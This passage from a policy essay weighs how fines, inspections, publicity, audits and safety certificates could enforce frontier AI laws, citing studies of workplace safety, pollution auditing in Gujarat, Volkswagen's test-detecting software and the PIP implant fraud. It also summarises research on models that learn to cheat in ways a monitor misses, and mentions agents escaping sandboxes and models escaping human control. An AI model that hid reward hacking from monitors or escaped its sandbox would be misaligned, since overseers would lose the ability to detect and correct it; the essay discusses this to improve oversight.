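SB 53's main penalty largely avoids this problem because it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But the problem remains when a company must pay for the harm it causes. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to pay the EU's maximum fine about 70 times. A pandemic that did $1 trillion of damage would cost nearly seven times that amount. A developer of that size has a financial reason to prevent disasters it could pay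 for, but no additional one to prevent much larger disasters.

A legislature can require developers to carry insurance, which gives an insurer with more money a reason to check their precautions. Private insurers would probably limit their coverage, though, leaving the largest losses uninsured. Polinsky and Shavell show that prison can be worth adding when an offender has too little wealth for a fine to deter. The same reasoning applies to developers abroad when an authority cannot collect fines from them.

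A malicious developer may want the harm itself. A group that intends to release a pathogen sees the deaths as part of the gain, and perhaps no penalty is large enough to outweigh them. Prison can still stop its members from trying again, but only if someone arrests them in time. Denying the group chips, model weights or materials is more promising than threatening it with punishment.

The threat of a fine after a catastrophe also fails to deter an executive who thinks a model might permanently escape human control, because no court would be left to impose it. The law has to punish dangerous conduct while courts still function, for example by penalising developers that release a model without the promised tests. SB 53's framework duty does this, which is its main advantage over a law that applies only after harm, but the $1 million cap on penalties is too low to make good use of it.

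A negligent developer hasn't weighed the penalty for a violation, because nobody there knows about the violation. A higher penalty can still give its managers a reason to hire compliance staff and test their alert systems. But it will have little effect if they don't know about the duty or can't tell which failures matter.

### Court orders and market withdrawal

Stopping a company's business can cost it much more than a fine. If a court suspended a model that brought in a fifth of the hypothetical developer's revenue, the company would lose about $1.1 billion in sales each month. A 5% chance of a one-month suspension would outweigh the $57 million gain.

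SB 53's penalty clause provides for civil penalties but does not mention injunctions. California could seek one under the Unfair Competition Law, but judges can refuse. ATRA reports that the judge who imposed $344 million in penalties in the pelvic mesh case denied the state an injunction and highlighted a letter from more than 70 physicians who praised the device. A judge considering whether to suspend an AI model could receive similar letters from hospitals and software companies that depend on it.

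If Europe supplied a fifth of the developer's revenue, an order from the European Commission withdrawing its models for three months would cost it $3.4 billion in sales, more than the maximum fine. The company may doubt that officials would issue such an order if it would also disrupt thousands of European businesses. The threat is more convincing when customers can switch easily to a rival's model.

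Withdrawal also works best on a new model. New models arrive every few months, and a developer that has already replaced a model loses little when officials remove it. Withdrawal doesn't affect models that a company uses only internally, like the one that did most of the hacking in July. For those, an authority would need an order that restricts training or testing.

A narrower order may be more useful than a suspension because a judge would be more willing to grant it. For example, the court could bar the developer from releasing another model until an outside expert confirms that it has run the missing tests. The developer can end the restriction by running the tests it promised, so its losses from the order grow only while it delays.

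### Evidence from inspections, fines and publicity

No one has measured how AI developers respond to penalties, because authorities have imposed hardly any. Studies of penalties for workplace safety and pollution violations give some idea of what works, but inspectors in those studies understood the rules well.

California's workplace safety agency inspects some businesses at random, so researchers can separate the effect of inspections from inspectors' tendency to visit dangerous workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and injury costs fell 26%. The study found no sign that inspections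 reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival.

A larger study of federal inspections reached a similar estimate. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They calculate that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect.

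The result is less certain than it looks. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the research, reviewed the analysis the team had specified in advance, which covered 13,251 workplaces. In that analysis, inspections reduced serious injuries by only 4%, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). This may be an underestimate, because 24% of the comparison workplaces were also inspected within the next three years. Inspections probably reduce serious injuries, but by a few per cent rather than by half.

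Fines had a much larger effect in a study of water pollution. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their discharges every month. After a regulator fined one mill, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across all mills in that state during the next year, and by about 27% in the second year. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, so most of the effect came from mills that learned the regulator was willing to act.

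Whether a fine was imposed mattered more than its size. A 10% larger fine was associated with only about 1% fewer violations. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had a much smaller effect than an extra fine. This suggests that one successful case under SB 53 could change developers' behaviour more than a moderate increase in its penalty cap.

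The study was not a randomised experiment, although the researchers controlled for each mill's history and for regulators' tendency to inspect likely offenders. Violations were also uncommon to begin with, occurring at a little over 2% of mills in an average month. Regulators already had monthly measurements, so a mill that exceeded its limit was mostly uncertain about whether it would be punished. An AI developer that skips a test can also hope that nobody will find out. A fine against one developer may persuade others that the state is serious about enforcement without making their violations any easier to detect.

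Publicity can have a similar effect on other companies. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that only the first appears in a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this difference to isolate the effect of publicity. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections for the same improvement. An earlier version of the study estimated 40 or more, so the comparison with inspections is rough.

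*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), the earlier version, also found that workplaces improved only where labour unions were strong, probably because employers feared workers would use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. AI researchers have some of the same power because rival companies compete to hire them. If a developer expects its best researchers to leave over a confirmed safety violation, it has a reason to avoid violations.

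Publicity may still deter AI developers less than it deterred factories. Most of OSHA's targets were obscure, so people learned something new from a local news story about them. The leading AI developers are in the news every day, so one more accusation may have little effect. An official finding that a developer broke its own framework would carry more weight than a watchdog group's accusation, but the state has to investigate before it can publish a finding. Business customers might respond more than the public does. Starbucks, for example, dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after an OSHA press release about it.

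*When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that among American paper mills in the 1980s, plants owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. If AI developers behave the same way, inspections will achieve more when credible sanctions follow them.

### Do penalties encourage concealment?

A company that has already broken a rule can spend money to hide it. Hiding pays if

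(p − q) × f > c

where *p* is the chance of a fine if the company does nothing, *q* is the lower chance if it hides the violation, *f* is the fine and *c* is the cost of hiding it. If hiding costs $5 million and halves the chance of a fine from 8% to 4%, it saves the company $40,000 under SB 53's cap and about $82 million under the EU's. The EU's fine gives the developer a much stronger reason to comply, but if the developer breaks the rule anyway, it also has a much stronger reason to cover up.

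Besides lowering fines, an authority can discourage companies from hiding violations by punishing concealment separately, as the EU does when a provider gives misleading answers to a formal request. It can also reduce fines for companies that report themselves. If a violation carries an 8% chance of a $100 million fine, the expected penalty is $8 million. An authority could let a company that confesses early pay slightly less than that. The expected penalty for breaking the rule would stay about the same, but a company that had already broken it would expect to pay less by confessing. Shimshack and Ward credit this idea to the economists Kaplow and Shavell.

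A discount for confessing only works if the authority would otherwise have a reasonable chance of catching the company. Under SB 53, a developer with an 8% chance of paying $1 million would save money on average by confessing only if the reduced penalty were under $80,000. Even then, it might keep quiet, because a confession could bring bad publicity and private lawsuits.

Evidence on whether penalties lead companies to hide more violations is limited. Shimshack and Ward found little difference between the number of violations mills reported with and without an inspector present, even after recent fines. If mills normally lied, they might have reported more when an inspector was there. But they could also have cleaned up temporarily for the inspector, so the test does not rule out lying. Mill employees also faced jail for deliberate misreporting, which gave them a personal reason to be honest.

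Choosing workplaces for inspection by their reported injury rates misses some dangerous firms whose rates are low because their reports are inaccurate, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*. An AI authority that concentrated its inspections on developers with many reported incidents would likewise miss some dangerous developers, and would give every developer a reason to report fewer incidents. It should also inspect some developers that report none.

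Penalties can lead to concealed misbehaviour, according to *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, November 2026), but the paper is about AI models, not the companies that build them. It analyses what happens when a developer penalises a model during training each time a monitor catches it cheating. In the paper's mathematical model, the penalty restores honest work on tasks the AI is confident it can solve. On other tasks, the AI learns to cheat in ways the monitor misses, provided that hiding is less of a disadvantage than the penalty it avoids and cheating is still more rewarding than honest work.

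The condition for hiding has the same form for a model as for a company, but the paper is not evidence about companies. Training pushes a model, over a great many attempts, towards whatever earns reward. A company makes far fewer decisions about whether to break a rule, and its employees can object or report violations. Even for models, the evidence is mixed. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs and looked for models that passed the coding tests they could see but failed hidden ones, a possible sign of cheating. Large gaps between visible and hidden test results appeared in 21 of 29 runs with no penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the strongest penalty.

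The paper does matter when an authority decides what to order a developer to fix. If a court told a developer to stop its agents from breaking out of their sandboxes, the developer might penalise every escape its monitor detected and then report that escapes had fallen to zero. The agents might have stopped escaping, or they might have learned to avoid the monitor. Hochberg recommends removing whatever rewarded the misbehaviour and checking the result with a second monitor that the developer has not used in training. If the second monitor still finds escapes that the first misses, the developer may have hidden the problem without fixing it, though the monitors could also disagree because one raises more false alarms.

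## How legal rules can support safety certification

A court that has to decide whether an AI model was reasonably safe must choose between experts who disagree. Its job is much easier if it has to decide instead whether the developer held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and told the certifier the truth. A safety certificate is a statement by an authorised outside body that a developer or model meets a stated standard. The certifier's experts assess the model in advance, so the court deals mainly with documents, dates and statements.

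Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) bases its proposal for certifying AI on the different strengths of courts and agencies. Scherer argues that courts are good at finding out what happened in one case but bad at weighing the overall risks of a technology, because each side can find an expert who supports it and the jury hears mostly about the features that led to one accident. A specialist agency can test a system before it hurts anyone.

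The law can support certification even if prosecutors bring few cases. It can define the standard, authorise the certifiers, punish false claims and give certified developers some benefit, such as protection from certain lawsuits. A developer that loses its certificate also loses the benefit, even if no one prosecutes it.

Requiring certification also makes some violations much easier to prove. In the earlier illustration, about 8% of violations ended in a sanction. Suppose the law instead required a certificate before release and the state kept a public register of certificates. Anyone could spot a release without one, so detection, evidence and proof might each succeed 95% of the time. If reaching the developer and imposing a sanction each still succeeded 70% of the time, about 42% of these violations would end in a sanction. Lying to a certifier would remain harder to detect, and a model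 with a valid certificate could still be dangerous if the tests missed something.

### Scherer's two levels of liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable precautions. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that the law should treat the development of frontier AI in the same way. Scherer would apply strict liability only to AI systems that lack a certificate:

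1. The developer tests its system in a closed environment, under rules set by a new government agency.
2. It gives the agency the complete source code, the test results and any other information relevant to safety.
3. The agency runs its own tests. It can certify the system for all uses or only for some.
4. If a certified system causes harm, the victim must prove negligence. If an uncertified system causes harm, the victim can recover the full loss from any company that developed, distributed, sold or operated it.
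5. If the parties dispute whether the system was still the certified version, a judge holds a hearing before the trial to establish when it changed.

A developer gains from certification if

C < p × L × (1 − n)

where *C* is the cost of certification, *p* is the probability of harm, *L* is the size of the loss and *n* is the chance that a victim can prove negligence. Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage, and victims could prove negligence 20% of the time. The developer's expected liability is $10 million a year without a certificate and $2 million with one, so certification is worth up to $8 million a year to it.

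Under Scherer's proposal, tests that follow the agency's rules would be exempt from strict liability, and Scherer suggests that the rules might forbid testing on networked computers. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's sandboxes could reach an internet-connected package store, so under such a rule OpenAI would probably have lost the exemption and had to compensate Hugging Face. The court would have had to decide whether the test computers had a network connection, which is much easier than deciding whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable.

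No legislature appears to have adopted Scherer's scheme. It would need an agency with enough experts to test every system that developers submit, and Scherer acknowledges that private companies can outbid the government for those experts.

### Conformity assessment and the code of practice in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a form of certification for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or AI in medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on many European products and enters the system in an EU database. Outside organisations called notified bodies assess certain biometric systems, as well as products such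 as medical devices that already needed outside approval. A provider that substantially modifies a system must repeat the assessment.

Officials can check for a missing mark or declaration without testing anything. The EU AI Act also fines providers up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading a notified body or an authority that asks for information. Self-assessment is weaker evidence of safety than an outside check, but the provider must still sign a specific statement that officials can later prove false.

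General-purpose models do not go through conformity assessment. Their providers can follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, whose safety chapter describes how to assess and reduce systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that year, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Until European standards are ready, a provider can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but a provider that doesn't follow the code must show the European Commission that its own methods are adequate. The code gives officials a detailed account of what compliance involves, and the Commission must consider a company's commitments under it when setting a fine. The code is not a certificate, because no outside body confirms that a signatory has followed it. Breaking the code is also not automatically a breach of the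 Act.

### Independent verification in the American states

American proposals rely more on private certifiers. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from a private regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed voluntary certification instead. Developers certified by a government-authorised private body would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from some or all liability. Ball's would protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

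California's SB 813 started out with a similar bargain. Its supporters included Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Legislators then weakened the protection in stages, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show:

- In March 2025, certification was a defence to claims for injury or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "civil immunity".
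- By May 2025, certification only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove.
- In the enacted version, an audit under a standard identified through the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI.

California's Assembly passed the final version of SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the Act gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must also develop procedures for suspending these organizations, for example over material misrepresentations in their audit reports. Developers do not have to use them. The Act authorises certifiers but does not create a certificate for models,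 and it sets no penalty for a developer that falsely claims to have passed an audit. The state would have to punish such a claim under another law, such as its Unfair Competition Law.

Newsom signed a companion law on auditors the same day. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that AI developers need to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor must sign a statement that the audit followed the Act, describe anything it could not assess and keep its records for at least ten years. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General.

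It will be easy to prove that an auditor was unregistered, but it may be harder to prove that one wrote a dishonest report. An earlier draft of the California Legislature's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* said that auditors must not "knowingly make a material misrepresentation in an audit report". The enacted law has no such ban, so the state would have to rely on the law's general requirements for integrity and objectivity, or on other laws.

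Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the two laws are a first step towards requiring more audits. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called the laws a step in the right direction.

Connecticut's legislature has passed a pilot scheme under which the state would approve up to five verification bodies, and developers that pass verification would get "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, according to Fathom. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) also reports that the pilot passed. Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea (Fathom (2026)). A draft bill in Ohio would create a presumption in favour of verified developers, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal.

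### Required audits and levels of assurance

Illinois will require audits from 2028 without offering protection from lawsuits. The auditor must describe material deviations from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and sign the results, according to the Illinois General Assembly. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

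Skipping the audit is itself a violation, and to prove it the state only has to show that a covered developer did not have one. If an audit finds likely violations, the Attorney General receives a signed account of them, though redactions may hide some of the detail. Uncovering those violations without the audit might have taken months of subpoenas.

A developer can receive a damning audit report under the Illinois Act and keep selling its models, so the audit is not a certificate. The audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, model reports and public statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident.

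Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. It recommends level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and a view of the whole company. Level 4 would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A certificate based on a level 1 audit would therefore be weak evidence that an evasive developer had told the truth.

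| Scheme | Is it compulsory? | Benefit to a developer that passes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's proposal | No, but uncertified systems face strict liability | Victims must prove negligence | Not adopted |
| EU conformity assessment | Yes, for high-risk systems | May sell the system in the EU | Law, but postponed to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
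| EU code of practice | No | Simpler way to show compliance | In use |
| California, SB 813 | No | Audit counts as evidence in court | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Evidentiary support in private lawsuits | Passed by the legislature |
| Illinois audits | Yes, for large frontier developers | Avoids the penalty for skipping the audit | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| AI Assurance Levels | No | None set by law | Proposal |

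### One developer from application to withdrawal

None of these schemes covers every stage in the life of a frontier model's certificate. Suppose a state combines parts of them and requires large developers to get a certificate before releasing a frontier model. Each certificate covers one version of a model under listed conditions, and a public register shows which certificates are valid. A fictional developer, Larkfield, plans to release a model in June.

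**Application.** In March, Larkfield's head of safety signs an application that lists the company's tests and gives the amount of computation used to train the model. It also gives the model's hash, a short code computed from its files that changes if anyone alters them. The application says that Larkfield ran all 90 of its biological-weapons tests, but the company ran only 30. To prove that Larkfield made a false statement, the state needs the application and the test records. It does not have to interpret a vague safety framework or show that the model was dangerous. The signed computation figure also helps the state show that the law covers the model, which can be difficult under SB 53.

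The false number may be an honest mistake. The law could set a small penalty for any false statement and a much larger one for a deliberate lie, so that the state would need to prove knowledge only for the larger penalty.

**Audit.** In April, the auditor asks for the results of all 90 tests. If Larkfield refuses, the dated request and reply prove the refusal, and the auditor can deny the certificate. If Larkfield forges the missing results, the forgery may go undetected for a while. But the auditor keeps copies of the submitted results that Larkfield cannot delete, and investigators can compare them with the real records if an employee comes forward. Larkfield instead admits that it has not run 60 of the tests, then runs them. It receives its certificate on the condition that it keeps a filter for biological-weapons requests switched on.

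Larkfield releases the model on 1 June. If it had done so without a certificate, its website and the register would have been enough to prove the violation. It would be harder to prove that Larkfield had released a version the auditor hadn't tested, because customers who use a model over the internet never receive its files. An inspector would have to compare the hash of the model on Larkfield's servers with the hash on the certificate.

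**Material change.** On 12 August, Larkfield switches off the filter to make the model respond faster. If the law required Larkfield to report only "material" changes, its lawyers could argue that this one did not count. The certificate should therefore list the changes that end it, such as further training or disabling a named safeguard. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Larkfield's server logs could then prove when the filter was switched off. If the state also adopted Scherer's liability rules, people the model harmed after that point would no longer have to prove negligence, as those harmed earlier would.

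A developer that updates its model every week could not repeat a full audit for each update. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional deep audits with automated monitoring, and adding reviews after major changes or serious incidents.

**Withdrawal.** The auditor discovers the change in September and withdraws the certificate on 1 October, but Larkfield keeps selling access until 8 October. The register and Larkfield's invoices prove seven days of unlawful sales, and a daily penalty would avoid most arguments over how to count the violations. Larkfield should be able to contest the withdrawal, but if the danger is urgent, it should not be able to keep selling during a long appeal.

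A certificate required only for release would not cover models that a company uses internally, so Brundage and colleagues want audits to include internal use. A legislature could also require a certificate for the testing environment before a developer runs agents with their safeguards switched off.

### Enforcement by insurers, buyers and suppliers

An attorney general may need years to win a case against Larkfield, but an insurer or customer could act on the day Larkfield's certificate disappears from the register.

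An insurer can make a valid certificate a condition of cover. If the developer lets the certificate lapse, it has to bear its own losses. If it lied in its application, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require explicit AI cover from frontier companies that want government contracts. The threat of losing cover works best on developers that could not pay for most accidents themselves.

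Business customers can require the certificate in their contracts and reserve the right to leave or claim a refund if it lapses. A witness at the Ohio hearing expected school systems and healthcare purchasers to be early adopters. The witness compared the idea to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods and other products. Fire insurers backed the laboratory in the 1890s, and many American retailers now expect its mark or an equivalent even where no law requires one.

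Losing customers could cost a developer far more than a fine. If the hypothetical developer with Anthropic's revenue lost 10% of its sales because its certificate had lapsed, it would lose about $570 million a month, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million for a violation of SB 53. But customers may stay if the uncertified model is much better than its rivals or switching is expensive.

When the US government is the buyer, it can also use the federal False Claims Act to recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes false claims to get paid. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In 2022, the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules in federal contracts. The employee received $2.61 million. An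 AI developer that lied about a certificate to win a federal contract could face the same kind of lawsuit. But the lie must have mattered to the government's decision to pay, so officials would weaken such cases if they kept paying developers whose certificates they knew had lapsed.

Cloud companies could refuse to host uncertified models or to rent large numbers of chips to uncertified developers. Scherer's liability rules would encourage them to refuse hosting, because a company that sells or operates an uncertified system could be liable for all the harm the system causes. A company that only rents out chips for training might not be liable. Some of the largest cloud companies have invested in AI developers, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

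### Do safe harbours protect careless companies?

A developer with a safe harbour may stop taking precautions that its certifier does not check. If its model then hurts someone, the victim may get no compensation. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

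How serious this problem is depends on what the victim could have claimed without the certificate. Under current American law, someone harmed by an AI system often has to prove negligence. Scherer would keep that rule for certified systems and make it easier to hold uncertified developers liable, so most victims would be no worse off. The first version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence even against a victim who could prove negligence, which makes the problem much more serious under that design.

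Lawmakers can also limit what a safe harbour covers. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, Ball would leave developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, including when an internal model escapes and attacks others. Under this rule, Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI. One participant in a discussion on the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional suggests reducing the protection to a rebuttable presumption when the harm exceeds a certain size. The participant also suggests making a developer liable for past harm serious enough to lead to the loss of its certificate. This would discourage carelessness, but a certifier might hesitate to withdraw a certificate if doing so exposed its client to billions of dollars in claims.

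A safe harbour should end if the developer lied to get it, and it need not stop an attorney general from seeking penalties. California avoided most of the danger of safe harbours by making audits only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit, but this gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit. Illinois avoids this trade-off by making audits compulsory.

### Can large companies capture the standard?

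The companies that know most about frontier AI benefit from a standard they already meet. SB 813 requires the state to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Large developers can afford to send people to every meeting, and they can more easily pay for audits whose cost might ruin a start-up. Certifiers may also depend on these developers financially. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of METR's AI credits from OpenAI.

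Some of this influence is unavoidable because officials need the companies' technical knowledge. A legislature can limit it by setting minimum requirements itself and publishing the reasons for any change to the standard. Exempting small developers of less capable models would reduce the burden on start-ups. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, likewise asks who would audit the auditors under a White House agreement on AI assessments. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and could benefit from formal accreditation.

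Under SB 53, each developer already writes the framework that the state judges it against. A common standard could be stricter than that even if large companies had influenced it, and rivals would have some reason to object to a requirement that suited only one of them. The bigger danger may be that a weak certificate reassures customers and legislators who would otherwise demand more.

### Developers that never apply

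Certification can make malicious developers easier to spot, even though they will not ask an auditor to inspect their work. If every legitimate model above a certain capability has a certificate, a hosting site or payment company can refuse to deal with an uncertified one without first deciding whether it is dangerous. If the law also made it a crime to release such a model without a certificate, prosecutors could charge the people responsible, once caught, without having to prove what they intended.

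Legal rules that support certification help only if the developer needs a business that checks certificates, or if the authorities can reach the developer. A group abroad that trains its own model and gives it away may need neither insurance nor customers. A certification standard that covers the security of model weights would still limit which models such a group could steal.

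## When a safety certificate can be trusted

Customers, insurers and courts can rely on a safety certificate only if developers that break the rules usually fail to get one. Suppose 20 developers apply and 4 of them don't meet the standard. The audit passes 95% of the 16 compliant developers, or about 15 on average. If it also passes half of the non-compliant developers, they make up about 12% of certificate holders. If it passes only one in ten non-compliant developers, their share is under 3%.

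The general formula for the non-compliant share of certificate holders is

b × f / (b × f + (1 − b) × c)

where *b* is the share of applicants that are non-compliant, *f* is the chance that the audit passes a non-compliant applicant and *c* is the chance that it passes a compliant one. Raising *c* from 95% to 100% in the first example hardly helps, because the non-compliant share only falls from 11.6% to 11.1%. The value of the certificate depends mostly on *f*, the chance that a cheat gets through.

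The share of applicants who are non-compliant matters too. If 10 of the 20 were non-compliant and the audit passed half of those 10, 34% of certificate holders would be non-compliant.

*f* is normally unknown, because a cheat that passes looks like any other certificate holder. To measure it, someone has to repeat the auditors' work independently, as a team of economists did in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

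Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000.

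Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant.
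- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but independent checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

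These results give a rough estimate of *f*. Under the old system, about 44% of readings should have shown a violation. Assuming auditors never failed a clean reading, they passed about 65% of the bad readings, and a third of all passes were false. On the same assumption, auditors under the new system passed about 14% of bad readings, and about 8% of passes were false.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore came from their incentives, not from hiring more honest firms.

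Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so owners had good reason to fear an honest report. An AI developer may have much less reason to fear one if the penalty is a $1 million fine.

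The researchers tested the four changes only as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests this change helped by itself. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors can take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checks them, and checks are weak if a plant can still hire an auditor known to be lenient.

Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. It bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that writes a damning report can still lose next year's contract. AI auditors may have more to lose from a false report than Gujarat's did, since journalists and rival researchers will read what they publish. Even so, Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping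 for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

SB 53 covers so few companies that randomly rechecking one audit in five would mean only one or two rechecks a year, so a state could instead repeat a random selection of the tests in every audit. The results would also be harder to interpret than smoke readings, because two competent teams can get different results when testing the same AI model.

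### Volkswagen's emissions software

An honest auditor can still certify a product that breaks the rules if the product can detect the test and behave differently during it. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. In those tests, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software monitored signals such as steering position, speed and how long the engine had been running, and it ran the emissions controls fully when these matched a test. On the road it turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

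Researchers exposed this fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean, so it commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from models sold in the United States. In 2013, the researchers drove three cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed the standard test in a California government laboratory.

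The researchers published their results in May 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Federal and state officials then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the difference. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software. In 2017, the company pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

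Rechecks like Gujarat's would not have caught Volkswagen's cheating. They repeat the auditor's test, so they expose a dishonest auditor but not a product that complies only during that test. Detecting Volkswagen's cheating required a different measurement, taken under conditions that the cars' software did not recognise as a test.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Certifiers can also miss a fraud even when the evidence is in records they have checked. Breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) went to more than 400,000 women in 68 countries, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. PIP had declared that it filled the implants with an approved silicone gel from the supplier Nusil, but from October 2002 it used a cheaper industrial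 gel. French health inspectors discovered this only in March 2010.

PIP's staff hid the cheap gel when they knew auditors were coming. The company also deleted its purchases of that gel from its computer records, but it did not alter the records of its Nusil purchases. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004. It made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors had inspected the purchasing department. A surprise visit would have revealed the fraud, and asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed that PIP was using something else.

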